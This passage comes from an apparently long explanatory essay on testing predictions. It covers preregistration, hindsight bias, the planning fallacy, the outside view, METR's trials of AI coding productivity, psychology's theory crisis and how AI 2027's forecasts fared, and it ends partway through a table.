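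Maziarz adds that researchers can design the plan itself to favor the result they want, which he calls *pre-hacking*. For example, some older antihistamines dry the mouth, so patients in a trial that compares one with a sugar pill may guess which they received. Their expectations may then make the drug look better than it is. A comparison pill that also dries the mouth would make guessing harder, but a company that wants a large effect can preregister the sugar pill and follow its plan exactly.

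Pre-hacking can also affect a whole field. Maziarz cites a count of nearly 7,000 ways to analyse a brain-scanning experiment. If journals reward surprising findings, each team has a reason to preregister a design or analysis that is likely to contradict earlier papers. The field could end up with many preregistered studies that disagree with one another.

Maziarz argues from researchers' incentives and from the sensitivity of results to small choices. He does not measure how often anyone tunes a plan, so pre-hacking may be common or rare. Pre-hacking is easier to criticise than p-hacking because anyone can read in the plan that the company used a sugar pill, while the analyses that a p-hacker threw away stay hidden. But readers may not see any trial runs that the company used to choose its design.

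### What defenders claim for it

Defenders of preregistration concede that it has limits. *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*, a point-by-point reply to Szollosi and colleagues, grants that preregistered work can be worthless and that other work can be excellent. *Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019) defends preregistration as "harm reduction", a modest aim that doesn't require it to produce better theories. Lakens (2025), one of Scheel's co-authors, says in lecture slides that preregistering does not itself make a study better or worse if the researchers are perfectly honest. He thinks it is valuable to people who put more trust in claims that have passed severe tests. To judge whether a hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false, readers need to know how many other analyses the researcher was free to try.

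Chris Donkin, one of Szollosi's co-authors, argued at the Royal Society workshop that preregistration replaces one arbitrary reason for choosing an analysis with another. Researchers choose it because they named it beforehand instead of because of its p-value. Bastian replied that choosing by p-value is the opposite of arbitrary, because it pushes the whole literature towards positive results. She is right about error rates. A researcher who picks one of 20 analyses without seeing the results has a 5% chance of a false positive, while one who picks the analysis with the lowest p-value may have a far higher chance.

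SIPS's *Even those with strong theories should preregister their studies* (2025), the summary of a conference talk, argues that researchers with strong theories should preregister rather than rely on others to work out what the theory predicts, because few people have the skill and time to establish whether a theory is strong and makes clear predictions. A dated prediction is much easier to check.

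Szollosi and colleagues and their critics are mostly talking about different uses of a study. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug works may not need a theory of how it works, but benefits from knowing that the stated 5% error rate is accurate. The ego-depletion researcher, who wants to learn whether a theory is true, would also have to show why the theory implies her hypothesis and say before the experiment what she would give up if the hypothesis failed.

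### Asking outsiders what they expect

A preregistration records what the researcher expects, but not whether anyone else expects the same. Researchers can find out by describing the study to people with no stake in it and collecting their forecasts before running it. If the result later seems obvious to everyone, the forecasts show whether these people predicted it.

Outsiders' forecasts also help to show whether a prediction was risky in Popper's sense. If a theory gives a result a probability of 70% and outsiders gave it 20%, a success favours the theory over the outsiders' view by a factor of 3.5, or 1.8 bits of evidence. If outsiders gave it 65%, the same success provides only about 0.1 bits. Forecasts cannot make up for a missing theory, however. If the 70% was only a psychologist's hunch, a success is evidence that her hunches are good, but it does not support a theory.

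Forecasts can also help people decide which studies to run. In a *decision market*, people trade on the results of several possible studies, and the organisers use the prices to choose among them. Felix Holzmeister, Magnus Johannesson and colleagues used one to select online experiments for replication and published the results in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025.

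## How can feedback accumulate while a theory goes untested?

Most people learn from work they never preregister. A company founder hears from customers every day, and a programmer sees at once whether the code runs. Such feedback can build up for years, as Adler's thousandfold experience did, without testing the person's theory of what they are doing. This can happen because nobody said what the theory predicts, because of how people remember results, or because of which results they look for.

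### An early product that nobody had a reason to use

Yudkowsky's chapter about people who resist making predictions also recounts a conversation with a startup founder who was developing a web application. The founder wanted to get a primitive version to users as fast as possible to see whether they wanted it. Yudkowsky predicted that they wouldn't. The founder replied that startups should test early and avoid overengineering, and was disheartened that one group of users had not wanted an early version.

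Founders call such a version a *minimum viable product*. Yudkowsky takes this to mean the smallest product that is the best tool in the world for some particular task, though many founders take it to mean the simplest thing that runs. If the product isn't the best tool for any task, users have no reason to switch to it and its maker has no reason to expect them to, so a rejection doesn't contradict anything the maker believed.

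Yudkowsky left out the details of the product, so the one in this example is invented. A founder believes that restaurant managers want an app that lets staff swap shifts by phone. The first version only displays the week's shifts, which managers already have in a spreadsheet. The probability that a manager rejects this version might be 95% if the founder is right and 98% if the founder is wrong. A rejection would then be only 98/95 times as likely if the founder is wrong, which amounts to 0.04 bits of evidence. Ten independent rejections would add up to less than half a bit. If the app could swap shifts, the probabilities might be 30% if the founder is right and 90% if the founder is wrong, and a single rejection would provide 1.6 bits.

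Yudkowsky does accept one kind of very early test. As soon as someone can use the product, the founder can sit a friend in front of it, predict which parts the friend will dislike or find difficult, and watch. The founder of the shift app might predict that the friend won't find Thursday's shifts without help. The founder can test that prediction with an unfinished product, but can't learn from it whether managers would adopt the finished one.

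The real founder may have had more of a theory than this account suggests, since people are rarely disheartened by a result unless they had hoped for a different one. But the founder apparently never said which users should adopt the early version or what they would use it for. Yudkowsky's advance prediction was also incomplete. He predicted a rejection before he heard about the disappointing group, but he named the task that group cared about only afterwards, adding that he thought he could have told the founder in advance.

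### Remembering that you knew it all along

People are poor judges of what they could have predicted. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. He told some of them nothing about how it ended and gave each of the others one of four possible outcomes as the true one. He then asked everyone how probable each outcome was, based on the account. People who had not been told an outcome gave a British victory a 34% probability on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the averages were 21% among people told no outcome and 38% among those told that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff got similar results when he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

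Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, he and Ruth Beyth also asked students to estimate the chances of various events. After the visits, the students tried to recall their own estimates. For events they thought had happened, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

This tendency, called *hindsight bias*, can hide a failed prediction from the person who made it. Suppose a founder's theory gave an outcome a probability of 20%, a rival theory gave it 60%, and the outcome occurred. The odds of the founder's theory relative to the rival should fall by a factor of 3. If the founder now remembers saying 60%, the two theories appear to have done equally well. Beyth and Fischhoff could detect this bias only because they had kept the original answers.

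### Looking only where you expect a yes

A written prediction doesn't help much if every rival theory makes the same one. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he would say whether each fitted. They were to announce the rule once they felt highly confident of it.

A typical student guesses that the numbers go up by two, tries 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hears "yes" both times. Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students got the rule right on their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced at least two, and one never announced a rule.

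| Numbers tried | Answer if the rule is "up by two" | Answer if the rule is "increasing" | Evidence between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Yes | Yes | None |
| 6, 4, 2 | No | No | None |
| 1, 2, 50 | No | Yes | Decisive |

A student can collect any number of yeses from sets like 8, 10, 12, each with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that it is often sensible to try cases where one expects a yes. If Wason's rule had been "even numbers that go up by two, with none above 10", 8, 10, 12 would have produced a "no" and refuted the guess. The strategy fails when the guess is narrower than the truth, as Wason had arranged. Similarly, if the founder of the shift app interviewed only managers of large restaurants, and they all liked the app, the interviews could not reveal that managers of small restaurants like it just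 as much.

### Learning that limes are like lemons

People can also find a reliable pattern and misunderstand why it holds. In 1747 James Lind, a British naval surgeon, tried six remedies on twelve sailors with scurvy, giving each remedy to two men. The pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to its fleet in 1795, and scurvy became rare on its ships. Nobody yet knew about vitamin C, and many people credited the juice's acidity.

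In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, which are also acidic citrus fruit but contain much less vitamin C. Steamships had by then shortened most voyages, so sailors usually reached fresh food before scurvy could develop. Crew after crew came home healthy, which seemed to show that lime juice worked. But they would probably have stayed healthy without it, so their health was almost no evidence for it.

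Scurvy broke out on a British Arctic expedition in 1875–76 even though the expedition carried lime juice. An official inquiry blamed the outbreak on the lack of juice during sledging trips. Researchers in London did not report until 1918, after feeding both juices to guinea pigs, that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as effective as fresh lemon juice. Yudkowsky was describing this kind of mistake when he warned that people without causal models learn only which things look alike.

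### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

Programmers who use AI tools can see what the tools produce many times a day, but in early 2025 a group of them were still wrong about whether the tools saved time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years.

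Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude models. The developers completed 246 tasks.

The developers forecast that AI would cut the time a task took by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. Afterwards, they still estimated that AI had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning also wrongly forecast reductions, of 39% and 38% respectively.

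The evidence of the slowdown came from times the developers had reported themselves, but they could not compare the same task done with and without AI. A developer who fixes a bug in two hours with AI cannot see that it would have taken an hour and forty minutes without it. The same developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. Ordinary work corrects that kind of forecast, because every finished task has a duration to compare with the guess.

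It is less clear why the developers' impressions were so favourable. Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings and found that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output, or idle. Some said working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken ease for speed. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison quotes Rush as saying the study does not fully explain the gap. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, attributes it partly to inexperience with AI. That may be right over a longer period, but the trial found no clear sign of learning over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

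In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant objected that he had held back tasks that seemed too daunting to risk doing without AI. A reader replied that he seemed to be searching for reasons to dismiss the result. The participant had a fair point about how far the slowdown applies to other work, and METR later found that many developers hold back tasks too. But holding back tasks can't explain the developers' mistaken impressions, because METR had asked them how much AI sped them up in the study itself.

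### What METR has found since

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The table shows how much task time changed when developers could use AI, as METR (2026) reported in February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Ten of them again, late 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
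| 47 new developers, late 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and by more than these figures suggest. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier, so the trial missed many of the tasks on which AI might have saved the most time. The developers may well have been right by this stage that AI sped them up, but their reluctance to work without it made that harder to check.

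The developers' forecasts now had some predictive value. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially.

People's reports of their own gains have grown much larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. They put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. METR suspects that they were using AI for extra tasks that were quick but not very important. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial.

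By October 2026, Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff's answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. The staff could still be right about their own productivity, since the two figures measure different things, but informal polls are not enough to establish that.

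METR has also tried giving everyone the same task, so that nobody can hold tasks back. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures the gain from a better AI model rather than from using AI at all, but nobody has to work without AI.

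### The case for trial and error

Lind found a cure for scurvy without knowing what caused it. If he had waited for a correct theory, sailors would have had to wait until the twentieth century for the cure. Companies that run websites do something similar with *A/B tests*, which show two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and compare the results. In 2012 an employee of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, suggested a small change to how it displayed advert headlines. Managers gave the idea low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer ran an A/B test. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States. Ron Kohavi, who led Microsoft's work on such experiments, reported that only about a third of the ideas it tested improved the measure they were meant to. If experts' models of users are that unreliable, it makes sense to try many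 ideas and keep what works.

Several people who replied to Yudkowsky's chapter defended the founder on these grounds. One commenter listed mistakes that early release can prevent, such as building an elaborate hypothesis when a simple test would do, or overestimating one's ability to model users. Founders can also become so attached to an announced plan that they avoid exposing it to failure. A founder with a detailed theory and no users risks all of these problems.

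Another commenter, a data scientist who also freelances, set prices by guessing and then finding out what people would pay. They didn't trust their own reasoning about markets and wouldn't bet a company on somebody else's. They also thought that people who say they don't want a model sometimes mean they would rather keep it unspoken, because writing it down would oversimplify it and make it worse.

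Exploration also supplies the hypotheses that people later test. Someone who knows nothing about restaurants can't derive a good prediction about managers, and might learn more from a week of watching managers work than from a week of writing down guesses.

How much theory is worth developing depends largely on how long a trial takes. Suppose one idea in ten works, and a good theory would raise that to one in three. Finding a success would then take three trials on average instead of ten. If a trial takes a day, the theory saves a week, so it isn't worth a month's work. If a trial takes three months because it requires building a product, the theory saves 21 months. Most A/B tests are closer to the first case, and many startups to the second.

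Trial and error usually involves more prediction than its defenders suggest. An A/B test compares two specified versions on a chosen measure, so it can show that the expected winner lost. The data scientist agreed that nobody can test every feature, and that choosing which ones to try requires some model of the world. Another commenter said that experience and intuition are enough for this. The reply was that they may be enough for roughly average results, but that doing much better probably requires a good theory. Bing's 12% gain shows that the new headlines worked on Bing, but without an explanation of why they worked, it is weak evidence that a similar change would help a news site.

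### Held-out data as a form of prediction

People who develop machine-learning models also rely on trial and error, often without a theory of which design will work best. They check each attempt on *held-out data*, examples kept out of training. Suppose a team has 10,000 emails labelled as spam or not spam. It trains a filter on 8,000 of them, runs the filter on the other 2,000, and compares its answers with the labels. The filter's answers count as advance predictions even though the labels already exist, because nobody adjusted the filter to fit those 2,000 emails. Checking on held-out emails protects the team from being misled by overfitting.

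The protection weakens if the team keeps using the same held-out emails to choose between filters. Suppose 100 filters each guess at random on 100 emails, half of them spam. They average 50 correct answers, but the best will typically get about 62 or 63 right. Reporting only that filter's score would be a kind of p-hacking. The team can avoid this by testing its chosen filter on a final set of emails that it uses only once.

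Held-out examples also usually come from the same source as the training examples, so a model can pass by learning a pattern that holds only in that source. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital in their data showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. A network could therefore do well by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from, and they found that networks can do this almost perfectly. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored well on held-out images from those hospitals, but clearly worse on images from a third.

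Even if a trained model scores well on data from a new source, that result doesn't test its developers' explanation of why it works. If the spam team believes its filter recognises requests for money, it could test that explanation by predicting that most spam will get through without those requests, then deleting them and running the filter on the edited emails.

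## Why do some researchers distrust theory, and what does that cost?

A team can build a good spam filter without knowing why it works. Some people go further and conclude from cases like this that having a theory is itself a risk, because people who believe a theory tend to explain away the evidence against it. There is good evidence for this view, most of it from people who made confident predictions and were wrong.

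### Foxes and hedgehogs

Over many years Philip Tetlock asked about 280 experts, including economists, political scientists and journalists, to forecast things like elections, inflation and wars. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report that across 28,000 predictions the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same.

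The experts' politics and qualifications made little difference to their accuracy, but their style of thinking did. Tetlock named two styles after an ancient Greek line, made famous by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, which says that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs applied a favourite theory to many subjects and often called an outcome certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many ideas and sources and expressed more doubt. The foxes beat random guessing by a modest margin, while the hedgehogs did worse than random guessing.

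Foxes are good forecasters, and they use many theories. In a public talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) described the smartest foxes as borrowing pieces of theory from many different hedgehogs. Formal statistical models beat both foxes and hedgehogs. These models mostly project past patterns forward rather than describe causes, but they are explicit, and people who use them have to commit to a number.

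Hedgehogs also predicted a few events that most people missed, such as the civil war in Yugoslavia and the collapse of the internet bubble. But they raised many false alarms, including one about a global depression that never came. Whether the hits are worth the false alarms depends on how much good a correct warning does and how much harm a false one does.

The economist John Cochrane, replying to Gardner and Tetlock, argued that the study had tested the wrong kind of prediction. It tested predictions of what would happen, while economists mostly try to predict what would happen *if* a government adopted some policy. Cochrane thought a few firm principles help more with the second kind, and gave the example of Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not bring unemployment down. Gardner and Tetlock doubted this defence but thought it deserved a test. They warned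 that the test would be hard, because a forecaster who is wrong can say that the government never carried out the policy as intended. Until someone runs that test, Friedman's success is weak evidence for hedgehogs, because it is a single famous case picked in hindsight.

The case against hedgehogs has also become weaker. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who forecast 199 events in a later tournament, and asked them to rate themselves on a scale from fox to hedgehog. The ratings did not predict accuracy. A separate test of open-mindedness did, but the correlation was only 0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. A single self-rating is a crude measure, so this does not overturn Tetlock's earlier result. But thinking of yourself as a fox is little reason to expect better forecasts.

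### The outside view

In 1957 the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish it early in 1963 for $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. People commit what the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the *planning fallacy* when they believe their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found the same mistake among 37 students predicting when they would hand in their final-year theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55.5, not counting four who had still not finished two semesters later. Only 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Fewer than half finished even by their worst-case date, which assumed that everything went as badly as it could.

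In another study, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. About 71% of their thoughts were about their plans for the task, and only 7% were about how past work had gone. They were taking the *inside view*, which means forecasting from the causes at work in the present case. The *outside view* means forecasting from how similar past cases went.

Planning in more detail can make the inside view worse. In a 2002 experiment by the same three psychologists, people who described when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

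*Planning for the planning fallacy* describes how to apply the outside view to large projects. The planner collects a sample of similar projects, works out how their costs or durations varied, and judges where the new project belongs in that range. There is some evidence that comparison with past cases helps forecasters too. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) gave randomly chosen forecasters less than an hour of training, which covered this principle among others. The training improved their accuracy by 6% to 11%. When trained forecasters labelled their reasoning with one or more of ten principles, the forecasts they based on comparison cases were the most accurate. But they chose when to use each principle, so the better forecasters may have used this one more.

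The outside view reduces optimism more reliably than it improves accuracy. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a short computer assignment and asked one group to imagine how they might end up finishing it as close to the deadline as they usually did. On average, this group predicted they would take 7 days and took 7, while students who weren't given this instruction predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. But the typical prediction was still off by 1.9 days in the first group, compared with 1.8 in the second. The first group's errors were just more evenly split between too early and too late.

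The thesis students' predictions were optimistic but still informative, since they had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times. A supervisor who told every student to expect 55 days would be right on average but would ignore what the students knew about how close they were to finishing. It would probably be better to combine the inside and outside views by multiplying each student's own estimate by about 1.6, the ratio of the average actual time to the average prediction. A student who says 20 days should then expect about 33, and one who says 50 should expect about 82.

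### How good advice turns into a norm against theories

Yudkowsky had recommended the outside view himself. His earlier essay *Planning Fallacy* tells readers with a familiar kind of project to ask how long similar projects took and to accept the answer, however long it sounds. In *Blind Empiricism*, he complains that people now use this advice as a reason not to build models at all.

Yudkowsky's example is a conversation with a second startup founder, whose product he disguises as improved "Snowshoes". The founder said that investors wanted companies that could return a thousand times their money, not twenty. Yudkowsky asked why he was not aiming for a thousand. The founder answered that most companies in a related industry, disguised as "Flippers", were not very large, so he should not expect his own to outgrow their average. Yudkowsky then asked how many people who used existing snowshoes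 would be better off with the new kind. This question seemed too much like fantasy to the founder, compared with asking what his company had to do next.

The founder also took his prices from the other industry. Flippers came in a Basic version and a preassembled Deluxe version, which sold for much more although assembly was easy. He expected similar prices for Snowshoes, and concluded that the Deluxe version would cost too much to ship and the Basic version would earn too little. Yudkowsky suggested that shoppers who cared about price all bought Basic flippers, so the only people buying Deluxe were those who didn't care about price. Snowshoes had a different use and little competition, so a Basic version might sell for nearly as much as a Deluxe one. The founder replied that nobody can understand every part of a market before acting, and that it would be easy to make up an explanation for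 the price difference.

Yudkowsky does not report how the company did, so his explanation of the prices may have been wrong. The conversation is more useful as an example of an *anti-theory norm*, a shared expectation that people should gather observations and avoid building or acting on explicit theories. The harm from such a norm is easier to see with invented numbers.

Suppose the average Flippers company sells 1,000 pairs in its first year, so the founder expects to sell 1,000 pairs of Snowshoes. If he sells 400, he learns that he did worse than average but not why. Suppose instead that he builds a simple model, estimating that 50,000 people use the old snowshoes, that 40% of them would be better off with his, that a quarter of those will hear of his product, and that a fifth of those who hear of it will buy it. The model also predicts 1,000 sales. When he sells 400, he can check each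 estimate, and might find that the first three were about right but that only 8% of those who heard of the product bought it. He should then look at his price or advertising, and has no reason to doubt that people have a use for better snowshoes.

A founder who thinks it arrogant to build such a model makes no specific predictions, so no result can show him which of his beliefs was wrong. He also gets no practice at modelling, so when he occasionally guesses at a cause, he is likely to guess badly, which will seem to confirm that theories only cause trouble.

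### Which past cases are comparable?

People who take the outside view must first choose a *reference class*, the set of past cases they treat as similar. Yudkowsky calls a dispute *reference class tennis* when each side insists on its own class and neither can show that the other's is wrong.

Before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, its intelligence agencies said with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but Iraq had none. Chang and colleagues point out that there was no record of analysts considering how common such weapons were. Only 8 of 194 countries (about 4%) had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them. Including chemical and biological weapons raises the figure to 26 countries (13%), and in the Middle East it was 3 of 18 (17%).

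These figures should have made the analysts less confident. But an analyst could have replied that Iraq used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and that the right comparison was with governments that had built such weapons and then obstructed inspectors. Very few governments fit that description, and the rate among them is probably much higher than 17%. Counting countries cannot show which comparison is better. The analysts would have had to ask why governments keep such weapons or give them up, which is an inside-view question.

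Yudkowsky concludes that the outside view works best when the cases have similar causes and people tend to be too optimistic, as with essays and Christmas shopping. In new situations, he thinks it often does much worse than a good theory. His example is the engineers who plotted the path of the first moon rocket before launch. But this example is unusually favorable to the inside view, because the engineers relied on physics that had passed centuries of tests. A founder's theory of who buys snowshoes may not have passed any.

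Peter McCluskey, an investor who reviewed Yudkowsky's book in 2017, agreed that people misuse the outside view and admitted he had done so himself. But he thought Yudkowsky went "a bit overboard" in attacking it and treated the inside and outside views as opposed. McCluskey preferred Tetlock's advice to look for comparison cases even when an event seems unique, then balance them against the details of the case. The thesis data support McCluskey, since the best forecast of a student's finishing date uses both views. The two men may differ mainly in emphasis, because Yudkowsky also says people need both observations and models.

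### Is the average person safer without a theory?

The best argument for the norm is that most people handle theories badly. Tetlock noticed that experts who had been wrong about the Iraq war rarely said their theory was mistaken. They said events had almost gone their way, or that they would be proved right later. Similarly, students who finished the computer assignment late put it down to more temporary and more specific causes than those who finished on time, so they had little reason to predict differently next time. The founder was also right that explanations are easy to invent. Economists, for example, offer them whenever the dollar rises. Someone who makes up theories easily and seldom drops them might well do better by copying the average.

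Yudkowsky concedes much of this. He says it took him a decade to learn to reliably stop rationalising, and he accepts that a rule against theories may protect people who have not learned to stop. But he objects that people who follow the rule never begin to learn. He would rather see twenty people "fail painfully" until one of them learns the skill than have nobody learn it, though he thinks there must be a better way.

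That is a bad bargain for the nineteen people who fail, though it might be a good one for a field that gains a lot from one success. Yudkowsky also gives no evidence that one in twenty would succeed. The founder could test his own model with less risk by basing his spending on the industry average and separately writing down what his model predicts for each decision. He can start to rely on the model if it does better than the average over a dozen decisions, and he has lost very little if it does worse.

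Even people who distrust theory cannot avoid models altogether. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock calls the division into foxes and hedgehogs a simplified model and adds, "Our minds are full of models. We couldn't function without them." The founder who expected to match the average Flippers company was assuming that the two markets worked alike. Because he never stated this as a theory, he never thought to test it.

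### Psychology's theory crisis

When psychologists found that many published results did not hold up, they mostly responded with better methods, such as larger samples and preregistration. These methods do not make a vague theory more precise. Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019) explain in *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology* how weak theories can also produce unreliable results.

They cite the theory that bodily movements and sensations activate related ideas. Psychologists have used it to predict that turning a roll of kitchen paper clockwise makes people more open to new experiences, and that holding hot coffee makes strangers seem warmer. Later studies failed to replicate either effect. But the theory implies only that some movements affect some judgements, so a researcher can always blame a failure on the choice of movement and try another.

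Oberauer and Lewandowsky compare this loose link with a tight one, in which the effect must exist if the theory is true. In both cases the theory starts with a 50% chance of being true, and a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive.

| | Loose link | Tight link |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the effect is real if the theory is true | 10% | 100% |
| Chance that the effect is real if the theory is false | 2% | 20% |
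| Theory after a successful study | 66% | 80% |
| Theory after a failed study | 48% | 20% |
| Share of successful studies that are false positives | About half | 4% |

When the link is loose, a failed study hardly affects the theory, and about half of the apparent successes are mistakes. Oberauer and Lewandowsky object to running each test only once and accepting the result by a standard designed for tight links. They do not object to loose searches themselves. Astronomers look for planets around other stars in much the same way, and finding none around one star does not count against the idea that such planets exist.

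They think the best way to tighten the link is to write a theory as a mathematical or computer model. SIMPLE, one such model of memory, implies that a longer delay between studying a list and recalling it must make recall worse. Experiments published in 2004 found evidence against this, and the theory's supporters could not claim that it had never predicted the effect.

*Beyond Statistical Ritual* traces the complaint to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued in 1978 that statistical methods were standing in for theoretical rigour. *Invisible Hands and Fine Calipers* finds little improvement since then and also recommends formal theories. The 2,225 papers that the journal *Psychological Science* published from 2009 to 2019 mention 359 theories, most of them only once.

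Critics disagree about where to start. Markus Eronen and Laura Bringmann think good theories are hard to build because psychology has too few solid findings to explain, its measures are doubtful, and causes are very hard to identify. Iris van Rooij and Giosuè Baggio think psychologists collect too many isolated effects and should first try to explain abilities, such as how people understand speech. They point out that some theories can fail before anyone runs an experiment. For example, a theory might say that people choose what to believe by comparing every combination of 50 possible beliefs. There are about 10¹⁵ combinations, far too many for a brain to compare.

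*There Is No Theory Crisis in Psychological Science* argues that "crisis" is the wrong word for weaknesses psychologists have known about for decades, and that theories of such complex subjects will always fall short of the standards of other sciences. This is a fair warning against expecting a psychological Einstein. But complexity does not excuse every vague theory, since SIMPLE made a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong.

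### Was machine learning alchemy?

Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, have had great success with little theory. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at the field's main conference for a ten-year-old paper written with Benjamin Recht. In his talk he said machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists made real advances in metalworking and glassmaking, but said they also believed much that was false. He thought alchemy was good enough for sharing photos but not for systems that affect health care or public debate. Rahimi and Recht also passed on an engineer's account of a model whose error rate rose from under 25% to almost 100% because another team had changed how the software rounded numbers.

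Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He said engineers usually build things before anyone can explain them, as they did with the telescope and the steam engine. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because researchers who preferred methods with mathematical guarantees had neglected neural networks for more than ten years, despite evidence that they worked.

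LeCun was right that insisting on theory first would have held the field back, but Rahimi was asking for simple experiments that test explanations, and he didn't ask researchers to wait for proofs. One of his targets was the usual explanation of *batch normalisation*, a technique that rescales the signals passing between a network's layers during training. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in each layer's inputs as earlier layers learn.

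In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested this explanation by adding random noise after the rescaling, so that the inputs shifted again. If the explanation was right, the noise should have removed most of the benefit, but the networks trained about as well as before. The technique worked, but the explanation engineers had for it was probably wrong. That did little harm where they could see that the technique worked, but it could have misled anyone who used the explanation to design a better technique.

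Weak theory does more harm in psychology than in machine learning. Machine-learning engineers can usually find out within days whether a design improves a score, so they make progress even when they misunderstand why it works. Psychologists have no such score for most of their questions, so they rely on theories to work out which effects to expect, and a false positive can go undetected for years before somebody tries to repeat the study.

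Theory has since become useful in parts of deep learning. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues used mathematical results about very wide networks to work out how to adjust a network's settings as it grows, so that the best learning rate for a small network is also the best for a large one. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. Their model outperformed the published 6.7-billion-parameter version, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the training. If the best settings had changed with size, the published results would have shown that the theory was wrong. In 2026 researchers still have no accepted theory from which they can predict everything a model will be able to do, given its design and training data, so they find out mainly by training and testing it.

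## How have recorded forecasts of AI progress turned out?

People who forecast AI progress have no accepted theory to work from, so they mostly rely on trends and judgement. Several have recorded numerical forecasts and checked them later. They came close on many test scores but badly underestimated how much money AI companies would make. They also found that people can agree on what happened and still disagree about how good a prediction was.

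### Did the world keep pace with AI 2027?

In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about a fictional AI company. In the story, AI takes over the company's programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person, by the end of that year. Kokotajlo had written a similar story in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the date on the earlier story could have mistaken it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years.

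*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, checks the newer story's first predictions. For each numerical prediction, the group estimated a *pace of progress*, which is 1 if the quantity moved as fast as in the story. If a test score rises ten points in six months in the story but takes a year to do so in reality, the pace is 0.5.

| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
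|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
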